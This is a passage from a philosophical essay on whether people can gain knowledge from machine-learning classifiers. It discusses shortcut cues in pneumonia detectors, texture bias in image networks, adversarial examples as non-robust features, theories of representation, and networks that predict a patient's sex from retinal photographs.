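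He states the idea with probabilities. Let $B$ mean that Henry believes there is a barn in front of him, $b$ that there is one, and $f$ that there is a facade. The chance that he believes in a barn when there isn't one is:

$$P(B \mid \neg b) = P(B \mid \neg b, f)\,P(f \mid \neg b) + P(B \mid \neg b, \neg f)\,P(\neg f \mid \neg b)$$

Henry nearly always mistakes a facade for a barn and almost never mistakes an empty field for one, so the result is close to $P(f \mid \neg b)$, the chance that a place without a barn has a facade. This chance is high because there are 999 facades near Henry. Facades and fields in other states hardly affect it, since he was unlikely to be there, and those in another galaxy don't matter at all. Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, and we can work that out without counting facades and fields in distant places.

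Zalabardo's full requirement uses a ratio. A person knows by tracking the truth only if she is much more likely to believe something when it is true than when it is false:

$$\frac{P(B \mid b)}{P(B \mid \neg b)}$$

He prefers the ratio because of an objection by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. A palaeontologist who knows that a certain dinosaur was a vegetarian might have become a carpenter instead and never thought about dinosaurs. That possibility lowers the chance that she would believe the truth about the dinosaur's diet, but it lowers the chance that she would believe a falsehood about it by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

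We can calculate this ratio for someone who believes whatever the jointly trained pneumonia detector reports. Zech and colleagues set the detector to catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test. At that setting, it also flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled set, 55% at Mount Sinai, and 77% at both NIH and Indiana. The ratio is therefore 3.2 for the pooled set, 1.7 for Mount Sinai, and between 1.2 and 1.3 for NIH and Indiana. A doctor who sees only Mount Sinai patients should use 1.7, which is far too low for knowledge. Zalabardo's weighting gives this figure because the doctor's patient was very unlikely to have been an NIH patient.

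For software, however, distance is a poor guide to the weights, because a company can send a detector to another continent overnight, while a hospital across the street may never use it. The weights would have to reflect how likely a particular user is to encounter a particular kind of image, so two doctors with the same detector could differ in what they know.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that almost no learned classifier would be reliable if every possible use counted towards its reliability, as reliabilists usually assume. Most of the images a classifier could receive are meaningless static, and it can misclassify even realistic photographs. In one experiment he cites, a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Changes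 over time also cause errors, as when programs that predicted demand for products stopped working because the pandemic changed what people bought.

Buijsman nevertheless thinks it obvious that people can get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, so reliability has to be counted over a smaller range. He suggests counting only cases where the resulting belief has the same content and the input is similar to the actual one. (Henderson and Horgan argued against such local counting in 2006, and wanted to include other ways the world might have been.)

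A reliabilist could try to get the same result by describing the process more narrowly, for example as believing the detector about Mount Sinai patients. Buijsman replies that the leading accounts divide up processes by the believer's evidence or by how people normally describe what she is doing. Her evidence is just that the system gave a certain answer, wherever the X-ray came from.

The restriction to beliefs with the same content makes good sense for medical tests. When Zech and colleagues tested the NIH detector on new NIH patients, its reports of no pneumonia were right 99.8% of the time and its reports of pneumonia were right 1.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 25.5%, which is misleading about both kinds of report.

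Similarity is harder to use. If the range includes only the actual image, every correct output comes from a perfectly reliable process. What makes two X-rays similar is also unclear. A radiologist would see two pictures of the same lungs as nearly identical even with different tokens in the corner, but a detector that relies on the tokens would treat them very differently. To choose a sensible range, we would need to know which differences affect the detector's output, and that requires knowing its cue.

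### Vandenburgh's case against mere reliability

Even with the range settled, a high score might not be enough. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are true, and that an accurate model can leave them unable to know this. This standard is stricter than that of computational reliabilism. His main example is a COVID-19 detector like those of DeGrave and colleagues, which relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders.

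He first compares the detector's correct outputs to Gettier cases, such as someone reading the time from a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right. The detector may likewise be right about a patient because of how the patient happened to stand.

Vandenburgh admits that the comparison isn't exact. Reading a clock is normally a good method, and the person was unlucky to meet a broken one, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck. He therefore adds a comparison with statistical evidence. Suppose that a bus causes a crash and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The bus probably belongs to Blue Bus, but nobody knows that it does, and a court should not hold the company liable on that basis. The 80% figure has no connection with this particular crash.

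Some detectors are accurate for a similar reason. In Indiana, the jointly trained pneumonia detector was right 99.9% of the time when it reported no pneumonia, but 99% of the images there showed no pneumonia anyway. Vandenburgh adds that developers train models for accuracy, which does not in itself favour features causally connected to the disease.

He then appeals to a popular view that we need knowledge before we act or stop inquiring. This seems too strict for medicine, where doctors often treat a suspected infection without knowing that the patient has it. His argument is more convincing when applied to relying on a detector without further checks, as a court would if it fined the bus company and closed the case.

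### Safety

Vandenburgh uses safety to explain what the accurate detector lacks. Philosophers often explain safety with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby world where the person holds it on the same basis. "Nearby" means relevantly similar to the actual world. The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because in a nearby world the person looks a minute later and still believes it is 8:14.

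For someone who simply believes a detector's output, the relevant worlds are the similar ones where it gives the same output. Vandenburgh shows that comparing images pixel by pixel is not a good way to measure how similar two worlds are. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel would have been different, although the world would have changed very little. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, which would make the images identical but require a much bigger change to the world.

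Vandenburgh suggests using probability instead, so that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the detector's output, is above some threshold. Suppose a detector reports COVID-19 both for patients who have it and for patients with SARS, a related disease. The detector's positive results are safe where SARS is very rare. At a hospital with many SARS patients, all of its positive results are unsafe, even the correct ones, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result. The proposal also fits Henry's case, where the facades matter because he is likely to come across them.

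In the bus example, there is a 20% chance that another company's bus caused the crash, which is presumably high enough to count as nearby. If Blue Bus ran 99.9% of the buses, the chance would be 0.1%, and a threshold of 1% would make the belief safe even though the evidence would still be purely statistical. So either the threshold must be extremely low, in which case hardly any medical test gives knowledge, or safety doesn't exclude everything Vandenburgh wanted it to exclude.

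On the positive side, his version of safety does not require a detector to resist every possible trick. Researchers can change a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but people are easy to fool too, for instance with mules painted to look like zebras. We can still recognise zebras at an ordinary zoo, because trickery threatens knowledge only where someone is likely to try it.

### Whether a hospital marker rules out knowledge

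Vandenburgh also wants models to use the right features, and he treats safety as a way to test this. If a detector relies on an irrelevant feature, it will probably be wrong when that feature is present and the disease is not. He cites DeGrave and colleagues, who found that their detectors did worse on images that combined healthy lungs with the background of a COVID-19 X-ray.

But a detector can use an irrelevant feature safely, as his own example shows. Let $x$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let $y$ be 1 if the image has a marker. The model calculates

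$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports the disease if $z$ is greater than 0.5. A sick patient gets 1.3 with the marker and 1 without it, while a healthy patient gets 0 either way. A heatmap might highlight the marker, and the marker really does change the score, but it never changes the answer. So finding that a detector responds to a hospital marker is not enough to show that its users lack knowledge. We would need to change the marker on the patient's X-ray and see whether the answer changes.

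Because the token detector described earlier depends entirely on its marker, its correct results are unsafe, and so aren't knowledge, even at the hospital that trained it. One in ten patients with a token there has no pneumonia, so a patient who gets a correct result could easily have been one of them.

If technicians at a hospital always followed a rule of adding a green token only after a laboratory had confirmed pneumonia, a detector that detects the token would almost never be wrong about a patient it flagged. It seems that a doctor who believed its result could know that her patient had pneumonia, just as she could by reading the laboratory report. The token isn't a feature of the lungs, but it is there because of the disease, so it isn't a causal shortcut in Vandenburgh's sense. The detector would be as little help to her as Clever Hans, since she could learn from it only what her colleagues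 had already found out.

The doctor would lose this knowledge if the rule became fragile. If the hospital were about to start putting green tokens on everyone, or if technicians often grabbed the wrong box, the same output about the same patient would no longer be safe, and she might have no way of noticing. The staff at Mount Sinai had no reason to think that changing how they stored emergency X-rays could affect a pneumonia detector, and a hospital that replaced its scanners would probably not expect an effect either.

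A hospital marker rules out knowledge only when the detector's answer depends on the marker and a patient without the disease could easily have had the same marker. This can happen when the detector is moved to another hospital, but also because of a new scanner, a careless technician or an ordinary healthy patient on the same ward.

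## Image classifiers that use texture and patterns people cannot see

Anyone can see that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray isn't part of the patient once someone points it out. The cues that classifiers use in ordinary photographs are often harder to judge. Some networks seem to recognise an elephant more by its skin than by its outline, and that skin is a real feature of elephants. Networks also respond to patterns too faint for people to see.

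### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common view among researchers that networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They made pictures for a conflict test, each with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

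People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a cat, an elephant or a bottle. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The table omits the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Answers that followed the shape | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
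| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings made only of edges. But networks often do badly on kinds of pictures they were not trained on, so Geirhos and colleagues put more weight on the conflict test.

They then gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. The original reliance on texture therefore came at least partly from the photographs, not just from the network's design.

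Texture is very informative in normal photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches nine pixels wide had the correct category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of normal ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. When the researchers trained and tested the modified version on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10.0%.

### Taking the cues away

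*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict pictures favoured texture. The "texture" often included colour and bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more of it. The icons may also have biased people towards shape, because they were silhouettes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the criticism about the background. Masking the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

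Burgert and colleagues instead ran removal tests on 800 photographs. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows what share of their original accuracy twenty people and three of the networks kept.

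| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50 most, while smoothing did little harm. If the network had relied mainly on texture, the reverse should have happened, since shuffling leaves the texture in place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

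The comparison between smoothing and shuffling is not quite fair. By the study's measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. When smoothing removed only about half of the texture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by a fifth, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen with no texture left. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, which could lower a network's accuracy whatever cue it uses.

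### Why the two tests can disagree

A network could classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict, but by shape when the texture is faint. It would then look texture-biased in Geirhos's experiment and lose little accuracy when Burgert smoothed the images.

This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 did so badly on shuffled pictures that still had their texture. When Burgert and colleagues removed two of the three cues, networks did best with shape, worse with texture, and very badly with colour.

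Part of the disagreement is about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crowded with bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of a bottle's neck local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks could therefore count as using texture in one experiment and local shape in the other.

The pieces in the 6 × 6 shuffle were about 37 pixels wide. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that could only use patches up to 33 pixels wide, it had the right category among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time. Small pieces of a photograph therefore contain most of the information a network needs to classify it, but the ordinary ResNet-50 apparently hadn't learned to do so using small pieces alone.

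### Newer models

The picture-and-text model CLIP scored close to people in every column of Burgert's table. Modern training also greatly improved ResNet-50's results without changing its design. Some other recent networks, such as EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

Conflict tests give less consistent results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mostly on texture, while networks whose training included language rely more on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that a family of models like CLIP showed no clear preference for shape on the usual conflict pictures, but a consistent one on a redesigned test. It is therefore risky to say that "networks use texture" without naming the network and the test.

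The subject of the pictures matters too. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The dependence on texture seems reasonable, since a ploughed field seen from above has a distinctive texture and little shape. Texture may go with the target everywhere or even be part of it, as an elephant's skin is, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

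### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a famous one, an altered photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. To a person, the altered photograph looks the same as the original.

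Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration often changes a pattern that people can't see but that does help to distinguish pandas from gibbons. Another natural explanation is that the alteration exploits some accident of the network's weights.

They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some $\rho$ above zero the average over all images satisfies

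$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is *robustly* useful if this survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make to each image, so that for some $\gamma$ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is *non-robust* if the attacker can push that average below zero.

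Suppose a feature for ear shape has an average of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. The worst average is 0.7, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern in the fur has an average of 0.3, but the attacker can shift it by 0.5, which takes the average to −0.2. The pattern helps with normal photographs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because using either one lowers the loss.

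### Learning from wrong labels

To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then picked a target category for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until the network classified it as the target, and changed the label to match. A picture of a bird might still look like a bird but be labelled "cat".

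In one version they picked the targets at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, which gave every bird, for example, the target "cat". They trained a new network on each version and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. They also repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
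|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is more surprising than the 63.3%, because under the fixed rule what people see in the photographs is misleading. A network that learned from the visible birds would label every normal bird a cat. The network could label a normal cat correctly only if it had learned the faint pattern that the alteration added, and if normal photographs of cats also contained that pattern. If the alterations had exploited only an accident of the first network's weights, the second network would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

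Unlike most retraining tests, this one is also evidence about the original network, because the researchers made each altered picture by finding changes that switched that network's answer. In effect, they also gave the network a conflict test, in which a picture showed a visible bird but contained an invisible cat pattern, and the network classified it as a cat.

The result would also explain why an adversarial example that fools one network often fools others. If the pattern is in the photographs, many networks will learn it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

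### Objections to the hidden patterns

The alterations might have slightly strengthened ordinary visible features of the target. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple model that could use only ten robust features. Trained on the random-target version, it classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so some of the new network's success there probably came from visible features. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. Visible features seem to account for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 total, which is 63.3%. But trained on the fixed-rule version, his model got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain the new network's more surprising success on that version.

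*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran looked for alterations that would fool one network but leave ten others unaffected. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the usual way. He then trained a network on pictures altered by his method and relabelled by a fixed rule. On normal photographs, this network gave the correct label only 2.5% of the time and the label set by the rule 75.9% of the time, because it had learned the visible content rather than the alterations.

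Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that networks trained on their fixed-rule pictures follow the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the usual method, and the results support this only partly. Under one limit on the size of the alterations, the new network followed the hidden pattern for 33.2% of normal photographs and the visible content for 27.3%. Under another limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

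Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, which had in effect supplied its labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it was copying something, but point out that it would not have worked on normal photographs unless the features it copied were useful there.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how general the patterns are. They made one set of pictures that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in several ways. The table gives each network's accuracy on a small version of ImageNet as a share of the accuracy reached by training on normal pictures.

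| Way of training | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Matching altered copies of the same picture | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Removing noise from pictures | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But a pattern can carry information about cats even if some methods fail to extract it, and networks trained with labels did use these patterns successfully on normal photographs. Still, the results make it less likely that the patterns are an important general property of cats.

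The patterns may also be less unfamiliar to people than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of something meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw strange adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label them. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

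### What the output "cat" is about

Suppose a network answers "cat" to a photograph of a bird with the cat pattern added. The answer is wrong if the output is about cats, but if the output is about the pattern, the answer is right and the network is good at detecting something its designers did not intend it to detect.

Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of a frog, which snaps at flies but also at small lead pellets. A state in its visual system responds to any small dark moving thing and triggers the snap. That state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. The frog is mistaken about the pellet only on the first two readings.

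On a *causal covariation* theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor objected that this view faces the *disjunction problem*. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so the state should mean "fly or pellet". But then the frog is right about the pellet, and it could never be wrong about anything that triggers the state. Similarly, the network's output would mean "cat, or bird with the cat pattern", and no adversarial example could make it wrong.

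Fodor's solution was to ask which causal link depends on which. A horse seen on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make him think "cow". Cows would still do so if horses never did, so the thought is about cows. This test suggests that the frog's state is about small, dark, moving things, since flies trigger it only because they have those features. Similarly, if cats make a network output "cat" only because of the faint pattern, the output is about the pattern. Removal tests could help show whether that is the case, but there would be no single answer for a network that uses ears, fur and the pattern together.

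Other theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. They usually understand a function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected something for. Daniel Dennett applies this idea to the frog, as Dimen (2025) explains on a personal blog. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake because of the evolutionary history that led frogs to snap, not because of anything in the frog's nervous system.

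History fits several descriptions of a state's function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* points out that dragonflies' ancestors survived by catching food but also by catching black things, because the black things around them were food. Fred Dretske would look to what the state indicated when it gained control over behaviour, which in a frog's normal pond was both flies and small dark things. Ruth Millikan would look at the systems that use the state. The frog's stomach gains nothing from a pellet, so she can say that the state represents food.

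For a network, training takes the place of evolution. The ordinary network learned from photographs in which the cats, their ears and the faint pattern all appeared together, so its training doesn't settle which of them its output has the function of indicating. The network trained under Ilyas's fixed rule was never rewarded for answering "cat" to a cat if every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird. On Dretske's view, its output presumably has the function of indicating the pattern, since nothing in its training connected the label with anything else about cats. Yet it labels 43.7% of normal photographs correctly.

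Millikan's approach could lead to a different answer if someone used this network to find photographs of cats. The output would help that person only when the picture contained a cat, so it would mean "cat". But that meaning would come from the person's purposes, and the same output would have another meaning if someone used the network to search for the pattern.

The last main answer is *role in inference*. On this view, a person's thought is about cats partly because she infers from it that the thing is an animal and isn't a dog. The frog's state leads only to a snap and a swallow, which may not be enough to make the state about flies rather than dark specks. A bare classifier doesn't meet the requirement, as it doesn't on Brandom's view of belief, so its output isn't about anything until someone reads the word "cat". The theory also has to explain how a vet and a small child can have the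 same animal in mind when they infer very different things from "cat".

None of these answers is generally accepted. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who thought that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post rejects that view and argues that the theories made important progress. A reliabilist can't set the question aside, because the answer affects which outputs count as true. The fixed-rule network is right 43.7% of the time if its outputs are about the labelled objects, and could be right much more often if they are about the patterns.

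### Artefacts that a science could use

A scientist may want to know whether the hidden patterns are worth studying. Buckner thinks that, besides real signal or random noise, some of them could be *artefacts*, which come partly from how a system processes its input but can still be useful for prediction.

A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. Its appearance depends on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would see it, but it shows where the light was coming from. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest. If he had moved to a place where bright screens also gave him migraines, an aura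 would no longer have been a good guide to where he was.

Scientists can use an artefact safely once they understand where it comes from. A lens flare may look like a glowing disc in the sky, but someone who knows about flares can use it to work out the position of the sun. Buckner speculates that networks which predict how proteins fold rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole protein, similar to the hidden patterns in photographs. Discarding these patterns might mean losing good predictions, but trusting them without understanding their source would be dangerous.

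He also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see bright contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dull to us. A scientist who ignored those contrasts might miss the reason a mating display works.

Researchers can test whether a pattern is an artefact by trying many methods on the same data, since a pattern that keeps turning up is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Ilyas's patterns do well on this test when only the network's design changes, but Li's results, published three years after Buckner's proposal, suggest that they do badly when the training method changes. This is some evidence that they are artefacts, though Buckner notes that researchers can't be sure what to vary until they know which choices produce which patterns.

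Buckner also suggests testing whether intervening on a pattern changes anything else. Medicine might stop his auras, but it wouldn't change the trees. By contrast, if altering a pattern in a protein made the protein fold as the network predicted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. The test is awkward to apply to photographs, because editing a picture doesn't change the cat in it, whether the edit removes the faint pattern or the cat's ears. A researcher would have to change something about the cat itself, photograph it again, and see whether the pattern had changed too.

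## Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the middle of the 19th century, apparently without noticing that men's retinas look different from women's. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could tell them apart in colour photographs, with an AUC of 0.97. The network is the closest machine counterpart to a chick sexer, but chick sexers could point to the bead, and no eye doctor knew which feature of the retina differed between the sexes.

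The same network also estimated patients' blood pressure, which is easier to explain because doctors already knew that high blood pressure affects the vessels of the retina. They had no such explanation for sex. In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Several groups have since trained networks that can tell sex from retinal photographs, though none of those described below matched Poplin's figure.

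### How often the networks are right

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that doctors built without writing code, using a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and validated it externally on photographs of 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

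Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, made the task harder by using photographs of about 16,000 patients at an eye clinic in Bern and keeping every picture, however diseased the eye or poor the image. The most recent figure comes from Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, who trained standard networks on photographs from a study of the general population.

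| Photographs used for testing | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank and EyePACS (Poplin's network) | 0.97 | – |
| UK Biobank (Korot's network) | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Moorfields (Korot's network) | – | 78.6% |
| Bern clinic | 0.80 | 73% |
| German National Cohort | – | 84% |

The drop at Moorfields probably has a different cause from the failures of the pneumonia detectors, though it resembles them. Recognising the hospital would hardly help a network predict sex, since women made up 56.0% of the UK Biobank test set and 54.2% of the Moorfields patients.

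Disease explains the drop better. The Moorfields patients included 108 with damage at the *fovea*, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network correctly identified the sex of 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others, and the second figure is close to its score on the mostly healthy volunteers. The test was also fairly easy, because both sets of photographs came from Britain and from cameras by the same manufacturer, and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some patients were in both.

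The UK Biobank labels mix the sex in health service records with what participants said about themselves. For one person in the test set, the label did not match the genetic sex. The network's answer did, so it was counted as an error. A single case could easily be luck, but the same answer was right about genetic sex and wrong about the label, which raises the question of which of the two is the network's target.

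### Where the heat maps pointed

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to see which parts of the photographs mattered to the predictions. For sex, the maps highlighted the *optic disc*, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Eye doctors who looked at the maps also often reported that they highlighted the *macula*, the area around the fovea. Korot's maps highlighted the disc and the main vessels, and Munk's highlighted the disc, the vessels and the macula.

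Together these are the main landmarks in a photograph of the retina, so learning that the network uses them is a little like learning that someone recognises faces by the eyes, nose and mouth. A heat map shows where a network gets its information but not what the information is. If the map highlights the disc, the network might be responding to the disc's size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or the vessels that cross it.

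Poor photographs can hide parts of the retina, which makes it possible to test whether a network needs them. Munk and colleagues picked 260 predictions at random and checked whether the disc and macula were visible in the photographs. The network got 145 of 206 right (70%) when they were visible, but only 25 of 54 (46%), no better than guessing, when they were not. Munk and colleagues conclude that a network needs to see these two areas.

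But a picture that hides the disc and macula may also hide the vessels, so the result doesn't show which of them the network needs. Korot's results also complicate the conclusion. Specialists had set aside 714 UK Biobank photographs because they couldn't see the disc, macula and main vessels well enough, and Korot's network classified 77.0% of them correctly. Perhaps those photographs were only blurred or dark, and the network could use traces too faint for the specialists to see, while some of the Bern photographs may have lacked those areas altogether.

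### From a network's pictures to facts about eyes

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to go further than heat maps. They made guesses based on what they saw in the network's pictures, then tested those guesses on real eyes. The work had four phases.

In the first, they trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, drawing on 4,746 images from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. It did much worse than Poplin's, with an AUC of 0.66 on new images from the public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver. Delavari and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images, since Poplin's network had about 540 times as many training images. A second network, trained with the sex labels shuffled at random, did no better than chance.

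In the second phase, the researchers used heat maps and *feature visualisation*, in which a program repeatedly alters a photograph to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions developed thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper and stood out more. In the "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers drew up 14 hypotheses from these pictures, for example that men have a larger disc, a darker area around it and more vessel branches.

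They then measured these features in 100 new photographs and kept nine hypotheses that passed a statistical test, although ten passed according to the paper's figures. They did not retest the tenth, which concerned how much of the macula the vessels cover. This is unfortunate because other studies had suggested that the macula was relevant.

In the last phase they tested the nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five passed. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual eyes vary.

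| In men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More nodes, where the traced branches meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper quarter on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The vessel differences shrank by about two-thirds or more. This often happens when researchers select the most promising results from a small sample, because some looked promising by luck, and it is why the fourth phase was necessary. The total length and the upper quarter only just passed. The 400 photographs came from 297 patients, so some people contributed both eyes, which can make the evidence for a weak difference look stronger than it is. All 500 photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital that supplied part of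 the training data, so nobody has shown that the differences hold elsewhere.

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is small, which helps explain why nobody had noticed it. A doctor who guessed "male" for every retina with more nodes than average, and "female" for the rest, would be right about 56% of the time.

### Training eye doctors

Delavari and colleagues next asked whether people could learn to use these differences. They tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each trial showed a man's retina beside a woman's, and the participant had to pick the man's. The training, which took about 15 minutes, consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

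| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists did no better than chance at first, and their years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage in learning the task. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the chick sexing experiment, in which novices caught up with professionals once someone told them where to look.

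The paper reports the doctors' improvement as $d = 2.63$, which researchers would normally call enormous. This figure expresses the gain in standard deviations of the doctors' scores. Those scores were all close together, so a gain of 14 percentage points was large compared with the differences between doctors. After training, a doctor still got about one pair in three wrong.

The task also allows a comparison between the doctors and the network, because an AUC is in effect how often the man's eye would be correctly picked from a pair. The doctors' 65.9% is therefore equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66, and the network's AUCs were 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues say the similar scores are consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had learned from the network.

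The doctors and the network have similar scores, but they could be getting different photographs right. It would be more informative to check whether they make mistakes about the same photographs, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with novices and professional chick sexers.

The doctors may have used other cues too. If the five differences were independent of each other, they would add up as follows:

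$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.19^2 + 0.24^2} \approx 0.55$$
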